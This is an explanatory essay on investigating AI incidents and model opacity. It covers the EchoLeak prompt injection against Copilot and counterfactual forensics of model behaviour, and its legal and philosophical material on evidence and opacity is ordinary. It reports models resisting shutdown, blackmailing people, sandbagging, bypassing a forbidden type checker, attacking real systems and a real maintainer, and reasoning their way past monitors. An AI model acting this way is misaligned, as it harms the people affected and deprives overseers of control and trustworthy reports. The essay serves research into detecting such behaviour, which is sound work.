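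All three types of factor can contribute to the same incident. In 2025 researchers reported a vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The email was a contextual factor, and the lack of an effective filter was a system factor. Ezell and colleagues could not determine the cognitive factor from public information. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised that it was not a user request and followed it anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the chain of thought and the history of Microsoft's defences.

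The framework assumes that an agent was involved in the incident, so it doesn't directly address whether one was. But some of the records it relies on can answer that question. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing every input and output of the model and the software around it, along with times, session identifiers and the exact version. An investigator can compare these with records kept elsewhere. If a server's records show that the agent's account deleted a database at 3.12, but the model's log contains no such command, a person or another program was probably using the account.

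Matching times can also connect an agent to an event that looks like an ordinary break-in. Suppose a firewall records eight suspicious connections in a week, and an agent was using its tools for 10% of that week. If all eight connections fall within those periods, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million, provided the connections are independent. If they came in a single burst, they count as roughly one event, and the probability is closer to 1 in 10. When the match is strong, the investigator can check the commands the agent issued at those moments, which may show directly whether it opened the connections, although the match doesn't show whether someone asked the agent to do so.

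All this depends on the records surviving. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed with some approved customers to store nothing unless the law required it. An investigation that begins two months after an event may therefore find no transcript. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation needs more time, and keeping logs longer when an agent can spend money or do other risky things.

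Storing logs for longer increases the risk to users' privacy, because the logs contain private information. Ezell and colleagues propose that public reports include only edited logs, with fuller versions available to investigators on request. Databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs. The developer usually has the best evidence but may have little reason to share it.

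### What courts do without the evidence

A court must eventually rule, even if a log is missing. When nobody can show what caused an event, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. The law can shift that burden with a presumption, which the court accepts as true until a party shows otherwise.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly. Previously, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption replaced section 69 in 2000. A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence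 that the software may have been faulty, and the other side must then prove that it worked.

The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, for shortfalls that its accounting system, Horizon, showed in their accounts. Faults in Horizon could create shortfalls when no money was missing. Courts convicted more than 700 people, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025) gives a reported figure of more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. In 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing convictions.

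The sub-postmasters could blame the computer, but they could not get the evidence that would have supported them. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew of faults that a sub-postmaster could not have seen, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The Post Office had also argued for the change in the law when the Law Commission consulted on it.

How much the presumption was to blame is open to dispute. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Under section 69, the Post Office might indeed have simply assured courts that Horizon was reliable. But it would at least have had to provide evidence for this, which defendants could have questioned,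 whereas the presumption let it win without saying anything about the records it held.

A computer can also be reliable in general and still be the most likely cause of a particular discrepancy. Suppose that in a hypothetical year, theft causes shortfalls at 20 of 10,000 branches and a bug causes them at 30 others. The software worked properly at 99.7% of branches, but the bug caused 60% of the shortfalls. A court that blamed theft for every shortfall because the software is generally reliable would convict 30 innocent people.

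The rise in prosecutions was a warning sign that no single trial would have revealed. PLC Magazine reports only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. On its figures, the yearly rate then rose about sevenfold. Better detection of theft could have explained some of the increase, but so could faulty software, and anyone weighing these explanations would have had good reason to test Horizon.

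Between January and April 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption. It proposed that any reform should apply to evidence generated by software, including AI, and not to material that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. An agent's transcript may contain both, since it records what the agent did and includes a chain of thought that the model generated. A minister also had to consider the burden of making prosecutors prove that every device works, since many cases involve computer evidence.

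In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing the presumption, then withdrew the amendment. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the responsible minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. Citing her letter to him, he said that in France digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols. He added that criminal justice in those countries had not come to a halt.

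The European Union has instead adopted presumptions that help the injured person. They apply to civil claims for compensation, so they do not conflict directly with the English rule on criminal evidence. Directive 2024/2853 on product liability treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Under Article 10, a claimant normally still has to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between them. But the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed evidence. The court also presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to provide. The manufacturer can rebut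 any of these presumptions.

Missing evidence therefore harms different parties under the two systems. In the English cases, it harmed sub-postmasters who could not inspect Horizon. Under the directive, a company that keeps poor records of its AI system risks losing a case that it might have won with better records. This gives developers a reason to store the logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend, although those logs may also help the claimant.

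The directive is less helpful for establishing whether an AI was responsible. A claimant has to identify the product, and can't do that from a 66% probability that some AI agent copied the charity's files. If a person directed the agent, its manufacturer can also argue that the product had no defect, since it did what its user asked.

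## Telling a deliberate act from a mistake

Suppose the charity's investigators establish that an agent copied the files and that nobody told it to. They still don't know whether it mistook the server for one it was supposed to back up, or copied the files despite having every indication that the charity would object. The answer affects what they should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of an agent that deletes its monitoring code. If the agent was confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was evading oversight, it would find a way round the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

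### Knowing and intending

Model forensics is investigation after the fact of why a model took a worrying action. Some researchers use the term more widely. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to work by Schneider and Breitinger on whether an AI caused an event at all and, if so, what triggered it. The Alignment Forum post adopts two definitions from Shah and colleagues:

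- A harmful act is misalignment if the AI knew that it went against the user's intent and did it anyway.
- A harmful act is a mistake if the AI did not realise that it was causing harm.

Both definitions depend on what the AI knew. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's intentions by its reasons for choosing an action. Ward and colleagues wanted a definition that people could test from behaviour, because many researchers avoid saying that an AI intends anything. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome from a different action would make that action at least as good for the agent.

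An agent that deletes its monitor makes the system faster and also leaves itself unwatched. One possible agent gains 10 points of utility from the faster system, and another gains 10 points from being unwatched.

| Situation | Agent that values speed | Agent that values being unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the monitor | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps the monitor | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the monitor, but the system is fast anyway | 10 | 0 |
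| Keeps the monitor, but nobody reads its reports | 0 | 10 |

Both agents delete the monitor, so the act alone does not distinguish them. But if the system were already fast, only the agent that values being unwatched would still have a reason to delete it. An investigator can therefore learn about an agent's reason through a counterfactual test, which changes the situation to see whether the behaviour changes.

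An act can be misaligned even if the agent did not intend the harm. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Similarly, the agent that values speed may know that its operator wants to keep the monitor. Deleting the monitor would then be misaligned, although the agent did not intend to escape oversight. What the agent knew matters when deciding whether it disregarded its operator, but its intention is more useful for predicting what it will do once the system is fast.

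Ward and colleagues also count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended. If a robot stops people from switching it off so that it can fetch coffee, it intends to stay on, but only in order to fetch the coffee. An agent could therefore resist shutdown deliberately without valuing survival for its own sake.

An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. If a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he has not killed his uncle intentionally. Investigators can't observe an AI's beliefs or utilities directly, but Ward and colleagues prove that its intentions can be inferred from its behaviour if it always adapts optimally to changes in its situation and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Language models often don't meet these conditions, so a counterfactual test on one provides evidence of intention rather than proof.

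### Forming and testing hypotheses

Investigators have to think of the right motive before they can test it. In one of Anthropic's tests, testers inserted false and defamatory material about Anthropic into real web search results, and Claude Opus 4.5 then fabricated results of its own. This looked like deception, but according to the Alignment Forum post, Anthropic found that the model had treated the material as a prompt injection (an attempt to hide instructions in what a model reads), which its training had taught it to ignore.

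Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) propose a two-step method in *Model Incrimination*. Investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted, without treating it as proof. They then test these hypotheses, mainly by editing the prompt or the environment and running the model again. Even a monitor that could answer any yes-or-no question about the model would not replace this method, because investigators would still need to know which questions to ask.

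The researchers practised on six environments in which models misbehave while using tools. They recommend that such environments give the model clear instructions and a legitimate way to complete the task, without nudging it towards misbehaving. Nobody knows the true reason for a model's behaviour in these environments, so the researchers look for agreement between several independent tests.

A longer post by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues describes a case where this worked fairly well. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that its main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the company's product to watch and target ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed concerns in the email to investors.

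The model's chain of thought mentioned human rights, securities law, the investors' interests and the company's reputation. The researchers removed these from the files one at a time. Removing the ethical content cut the disclosure rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together. As a control, they replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, and the disclosures stopped.

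One of their findings shows how a counterfactual test can miss a cause. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but lowered the rate once several other factors were removed. An example from Ward and colleagues helps explain this. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough. If each is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, she gains 7 by donating. Without the tax deduction she would still gain 3, so she would still donate, and an investigator who removed only the deduction would wrongly conclude that it played no part. If a second benefit were also removed, she would lose 1 by donating, so she would keep her money.

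Edits can also change more than the investigator intended. When Singh, Kroiz and colleagues varied the recipient of the email, the model disclosed concerns to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. They infer that the recipient's financial stake matters and that public accountability isn't the main motive. But changing the recipient also changes the purpose of the email, and a board has more reason than a landlord to expect a frank account of the company's legal problems. The result shows clearly that disclosure varies with the recipient, but it is weaker evidence about why.

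### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

The researchers' investigation of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, shows how far the method can separate a deliberate act from a mistake. They asked the model to set up a type checker, a program that finds places where code uses the wrong kind of data, and to make it run automatically whenever someone committed a change (saved it to the project's history). The model then had to commit a small file of its own.

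The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or bypass the checker, and the prompt ruled out bypassing it. The model did so anyway in 13% of runs. In its chain of thought, it often made remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes claimed that its approach was more proper than the user's.

These remarks suggested that the model was avoiding effort. If so, it should use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate of workarounds fell smoothly.

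They also tested whether the model had misunderstood its instructions. If it thought it was meant to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when they described the situation in the third person and asked what to do. It never did. Together, these results are good evidence for what the researchers call laziness, a tendency to choose options that take less effort. The word describes a pattern in the model's choices and does not imply that the model gets tired.

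The researchers then looked for signs that the model knew the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, where a narrow review would miss the workaround while a broad one would reveal it. If the model was hiding the workaround, it should choose the narrow review more often in runs where it had used one than in runs where it had fixed the errors. The researchers found no such difference, and concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

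They acknowledge that they could easily be wrong. The model may have realised that the review was a test, or found the choice confusing. It may also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal one. Finding nothing is more reassuring if the test was likely to catch a model that did know. Suppose an investigator gives misalignment a 30% chance beforehand, and the test never gives a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the probability to 8% if the test would catch 80% of misaligned models, but only to 26% if it would catch 20%.

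The review test is also stricter than the definition of misalignment, since an employee can knowingly ignore an instruction without covering it up. Kimi's answers in the third person suggest that it had enough information to know what the user wanted, so the workaround may fit the definition even though the model did not hide it. It is safer to conclude that the researchers found no concealment than that the model did not know what the user wanted.

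### Three alarms and their explanations

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some models solving maths problems disabled a script that was about to shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated and concluded that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, though the behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the prompt explicitly gave the shutdown instruction priority, the models stopped resisting.

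Schlatter and colleagues later tested more models. They agreed that the clarity of the instruction affected the results, but reported that some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a prompt can explicitly forbid interference without stating which instruction takes priority, and the teams did not test exactly the same models and prompts. A model that disables the script to finish its maths may also resemble the coffee robot, which resisted deliberately, but only as a means to an end.

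The blackmail results are harder to explain as confusion. In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic put models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them access to sensitive information, and threatened their goals or continued operation. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that models sometimes chose harmful strategies when these were the most direct route to their objective. Some blackmailed people, and in an extreme scenario some withheld an action that would have saved a life.

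In a later investigation, Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling the model to analyse its situation and the implications for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Claude Opus 4.1 then resorted to blackmail in 18% of runs, down from 86%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought had a negligible effect on how often models blackmailed someone.

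These results are good evidence that the prompt had exaggerated the behaviour, and they cast doubt on self-preservation as the motive. But they don't show that the blackmail was a mistake, because the instruction did not tell the model that anyone would approve of blackmail, and the model still blackmailed in 18% of runs.

Anthropic's own study found that the rate depended heavily on the threat and the available strategies. *Propensity Inference* (2026) gives some support to the emphasis on the situation. It measured the effects of twelve factors across several environments and also found that goal conflicts and threats increased unsanctioned behaviour. Anthropic still treats the behaviour as a fault to correct, and says in a follow-up that it has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

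The third alarm involved sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In this type of test, a model taking a maths exam finds a document saying that too high a score will affect its deployment. If it then does badly, it seems to be protecting itself. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues ran a close variant with DeepSeek R1 and found that the model often interpreted the document as an instruction to underperform. This is plausible because the documents a model finds during reinforcement learning are usually relevant to its task.

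If R1 thought it was following instructions, its poor score was a mistake in the sense used here. But this explanation may not apply to every model. The researchers got similar results for OpenAI's o3 in their main tests, but could not read its full chain of thought. After a critic objected that confusion did not fully explain o3's behaviour, they accepted that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly.

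### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made a broader criticism of research into scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Researchers had reported apes combining signs in ways that looked like sentences. But when Herbert Terrace and his colleagues studied video of their own chimpanzee, Nim, they concluded that his teachers had prompted much of his signing.

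Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They argued that researchers attributed human traits to AI too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The blackmail prompt is a good example, because telling the model to think about continuing to pursue its goals may have affected it much as the teachers' cues affected Nim.

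Some of the later work answers part of this criticism. The whistleblowing study reported rates over many runs, had a control condition and tested motives separately. *Propensity Inference* also guarded against regression to the mean. Researchers who select the most dramatic scenario tend to overestimate its effect, because the result is usually less extreme when repeated. As for theory, Ward and colleagues' definition specifies what evidence would count for or against an intention.

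However, nobody knows how often these investigations reach the wrong answer. Researchers could find out by testing investigators on cases with a known cause. The Alignment Forum post suggests a test in which an agent has to repay a friend $500. In one version, the agent's prompt tells it to send the money to a stranger whose email address differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the agent tries to pay the friend, but researchers then edit the transcript so that the wrong address appears throughout. Both transcripts end with the same payment, but a good investigator should conclude that only the first agent diverted the money deliberately.

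The comparison with apes also has a limit. If Nim's teachers prompted his signs, the claim that he had learned language fails, but an AI's harmful act remains a problem even if something in its prompt triggered it, because users may write similar prompts. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know how easily ordinary prompts trigger the act and whether the model would do it without such a trigger.

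### A benign reading that Anthropic withdrew

The Alignment Forum post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations, including the shutdown, blackmail and sandbagging cases. The examples were chosen to show that this happens, so we can't use the list to estimate how often an alarm is false. Some explanations are less reassuring than others. One is that Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively because of an overzealous drive to complete its user's goals. Anthropic has since described reckless actions by the same model as a milder form of misalignment that later had serious consequences.

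Those consequences occurred during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

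In July 2026 Anthropic attributed this and two other incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as simulated in their chains of thought. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

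Anthropic's main evidence came from counterfactual tests. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed fresh copies of the model tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to think the outputs came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that justified continuing, and that it was reckless about harm.

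The same approach gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In its chain of thought, the model identified the company as real but assumed that the test covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A mistake about permission therefore explains much of its behaviour, although Anthropic still considers the failure to check reckless.

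An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, which made it seem the least worrying. But when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. A single transcript can make a model look more or less careful than it is.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines another incident, from UK AISI's own tests in July. Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Its chain of thought described the maintainer as a simulated "persona".

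On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of the agent's earlier work with a summary. The investigators edited the summary from just before the attack and let the model continue with simulated tools. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They also asked the model directly about the situation, and with about four clarifications it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

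When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition usually stopped it, but evidence that it would harm a real person did not. An investigator who tested only the prohibition might have concluded that the model had misunderstood its instructions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked whether the model had simply reasoned badly. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a trap, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the correct date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable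 Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the goal of completing the task.

The difference between models is good evidence against a simple lack of ability. The one-sidedness of the arguments is weaker evidence, because the maintainer was human. Flaws are easier to miss in an argument for a true conclusion, and almost any argument for a false one will have a flaw. Repeating the test with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model's errors still favoured attacking.

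Motivated reasoning does not fit neatly into either of the definitions from model forensics. Judging by its chain of thought during the attack, Mythos 5 often did not realise that it was harming a real person, so it made a mistake. But if we go by its answer to a direct question, it had the information and attacked anyway. Criminal law has a similar problem with people who avoid finding out an inconvenient fact, and often treats them as if they knew it. An operator may not be able to stop the model just by correcting its information.

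Habitually accepting benign explanations would also weaken monitoring. Anthropic found that a monitor relying on the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states that it is in a simulation. Without assuming the worst about every incident, an operator can restrict an agent's access straight away and relax the restrictions if tests support an innocent explanation.

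### Unstable motives, recognised tests and deniable acts

These investigations all look for a motive, but a language model may not have a stable one. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, raises the possibility that a model could hold a belief while producing one token but not while producing another. One part of its network could also drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. The question of what "the model" wanted would then have no single answer.

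The Alignment Forum post avoids some of this problem by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour in many contexts, an approach much like Dennett's intentional stance. On this definition, laziness is a useful explanation of Kimi's workarounds only if it also predicts what the model does in other tedious tasks. Workarounds fell smoothly as errors became fewer, which gives the explanation some support, but this result comes from a single task.

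Results from UK AISI show this instability in practice. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in their main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models and slight or absent in the others. An investigator who asks a single question may therefore be measuring the effect of its wording as much as the model's knowledge.

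A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues distinguish between noticing that a situation is artificial and working out what the test measures, because only the second would help a model game the result. In the whistleblowing study, the model mentioned a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. This is reassuring, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

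Models that recognise a test may behave worse or better because of it. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes worked out which misaligned action a test was looking for and deliberately took it. Other models may behave better because they suspect a test. In 100 simulated scenarios based on the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's results are even harder to interpret, because it attempted delivery in 32% of runs but stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated.

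A capable and misaligned model might avoid all these tests by acting only where it could plausibly claim a mistake. A contradiction between its chain of thought and its report to the user would still expose it. UK AISI looked for such contradictions in tests where a model continues work that already includes sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the history included reasoning about it, its reasoning and its output diverged in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what causes this difference.

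If the chain of thought contains nothing suspicious, investigators can look for a pattern across many acts. Suppose an agent introduces a bug into 5% of the ordinary files it edits. If it edits 200 files of the code that monitors it, investigators would expect about 10 bugs, and any one of them could be an honest mistake. If they find 18, the probability of the agent making at least that many at its usual error rate is about 1.2%. The monitoring code might be harder to write, so investigators should compare it with equally difficult code that monitors something else. If the agent makes more errors only in the code that monitors it, difficulty doesn't explain the pattern.

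## What stays hidden when every number in a model can be read

Counterfactual tests study a model from the outside. Its developer can also read every weight, and so can anyone else if the weights are published. But someone who has all the numbers may still not know what rule they carry out, what happened in a particular run, or what the model's success shows about the world.

### Opaque to whom?

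A widely used definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). The paper calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that is relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this.

Ordinary opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A payroll program is opaque to a clerk who can't read code, but may stop being opaque to her if she learns. People can't learn to understand a process that is essentially opaque to them. Humphreys puts most processes in computational science in this group because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

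Even when every weight in a large language model can be read, a person can't feasibly do the model's calculations by hand. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. At one operation a second, a person would need about 4,400 years to calculate a single token.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that a computation's size is an obstacle to understanding it, but its speed is not. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Checking a long run could take more than a lifetime, and a person who finished might still not understand how the steps worked together. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water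 would produce "a mountain of computer tape", in which it would be hard to recognise turbulence or temperature.

The definition leaves open which facts are relevant. Humphreys points out that one mathematician may rely on a step in a proof that another considers trivial. People have also long asked whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know how it works. An operator who wants to know how often a model's answers are right may need only a record of tests, while one who wants to know why it fails on certain inputs needs to know much more about how it works.

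### What access to the weights provides

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state conceals how a system works. The second is lack of expertise, where people can't read the code. The third comes from scale, because machine learning adjusts huge numbers of values together in a way that doesn't match how people reason. Publishing a model's weights reduces secrecy but does little about the other two forms. Even then, the developer may still withhold the training data.

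Creel sets secrecy and lack of expertise aside and considers systems that are opaque even to the skilled people who build and use them. She divides transparency into three kinds:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule that turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

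A made-up network that controls an alarm shows how these come apart. It has two sensors, *x* and *y*, each reading 0 or 1, and three units:

*A* = 1 if *x* + *y* > 0.5, otherwise 0

*B* = 1 if *x* + *y* > 1.5, otherwise 0

alarm = 1 if *A* − *B* > 0.5, otherwise 0

Anyone can trace what this network does with given readings. If both sensors read 1, then *A* and *B* are both 1, *A* − *B* is 0, and the alarm stays silent. But the rule, which is to sound the alarm when exactly one sensor reads 1, isn't written in any of the numbers. To find it, a reader has to try all four combinations, or notice that *A* detects whether at least one sensor is active and *B* detects whether both are. With 100 sensors there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try.

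Creel makes the same point about large networks. Someone with the weights and an image could in principle trace every unit's response and predict the network's classification, but the trace would not explain why the classification succeeds or how much each unit contributed. Developers have functional transparency about the learning algorithm but not about the rule it produced. Tracing one input isn't enough to make a program transparent. If it were, a program would count as transparent whenever a single path through it was simple, such as one that immediately returns an error message.

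| Kind of transparency | What the weights provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A complete description from which someone might work out the rule | The rule itself |
| Structural | The arithmetic at each step | How the steps combine to carry out the rule |
| Run | One ingredient of the run | The input, the hardware and the other software |

Anthropic's compiler bug is an example of run opacity, because the compiled program could return the wrong tokens even if nothing was wrong with Claude's weights. One of Creel's examples is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data in a way that reading the program would not reveal.

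Programs that people wrote can also be opaque. Creel describes climate models that have accumulated kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. She also reports that cosmologists calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They knew what both were supposed to calculate, but found coding errors only by comparing the results, which they could do without first understanding all the code.

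### The circuit with disconnected cells

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) shows that a small system whose design anyone can read can still be very hard to explain. Thompson used a chip whose cells software can rewire. He wanted a 10 × 10 block of cells to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

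A program produced the circuit without a human designer. It started with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits, and tested every one on the real chip with five half-second bursts of each tone. It scored each configuration by how much its average output differed between the tones, then made the next generation by recombining and randomly altering the better ones. The last faults disappeared after about 4,100 generations. The experiment took two to three weeks.

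Thompson could read all 1,800 bits. He traced every connection that could lead to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then held individual cells at a constant value to see whether the circuit got worse. Only 32 cells mattered, but some of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant made the circuit much worse even though the cell's own output went nowhere, but two active connections did pass through it. Thompson suggested that the disconnected cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

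The circuit also depended on its physical surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but outside that range its output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When Thompson moved the best configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different configuration from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

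Later analysis explained much of the timing. The circuit responds to how long the input stays high, which is 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the feedback loops in two parts of the circuit settle into a fixed state. The output changes only after the input falls again, and reaches the right level within 200 nanoseconds. A clue to how this works comes from an early ancestor of the circuit, which oscillated after each pulse at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Part of the final circuit oscillates in a similar way, and other parts turn the difference into a steady output.

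Something has to preserve the length of the pulse while the circuit is inactive. The analysts measured power consumption, monitored internal signals and built a detector for very short pulses, but found no activity during that interval. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour, and parts of the circuit's workings remained unknown.

Burrell's three forms of opacity don't cover this case well, because nobody hid the design, Thompson was an expert, and 32 cells is a small number. Creel's run transparency fits better. The configuration describes the chip as a set of logic gates, but the program had selected configurations for their effects on a real piece of silicon, including any that the description leaves out.

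*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity does not arise from the limitations of the person trying to understand the system. The circuit partly supports this, because no amount of skill at reading configurations would have revealed what the disconnected cells did. But later measurements explained things Thompson had not known in 1996, so at least some of the opacity came from gaps in the information available to him. The case doesn't show that any of the opacity was essential in Humphreys's sense.

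### Predicting race from X-rays

Engineers at least knew what information Thompson's circuit was using, because they had supplied the tones. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that standard image-recognition networks could be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, in which radiologists see no sign of race.

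The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the pattern of disease and breast density each reached 0.61. The networks still performed well when the researchers removed information about bone density. The networks even worked on images filtered so heavily that the researchers could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

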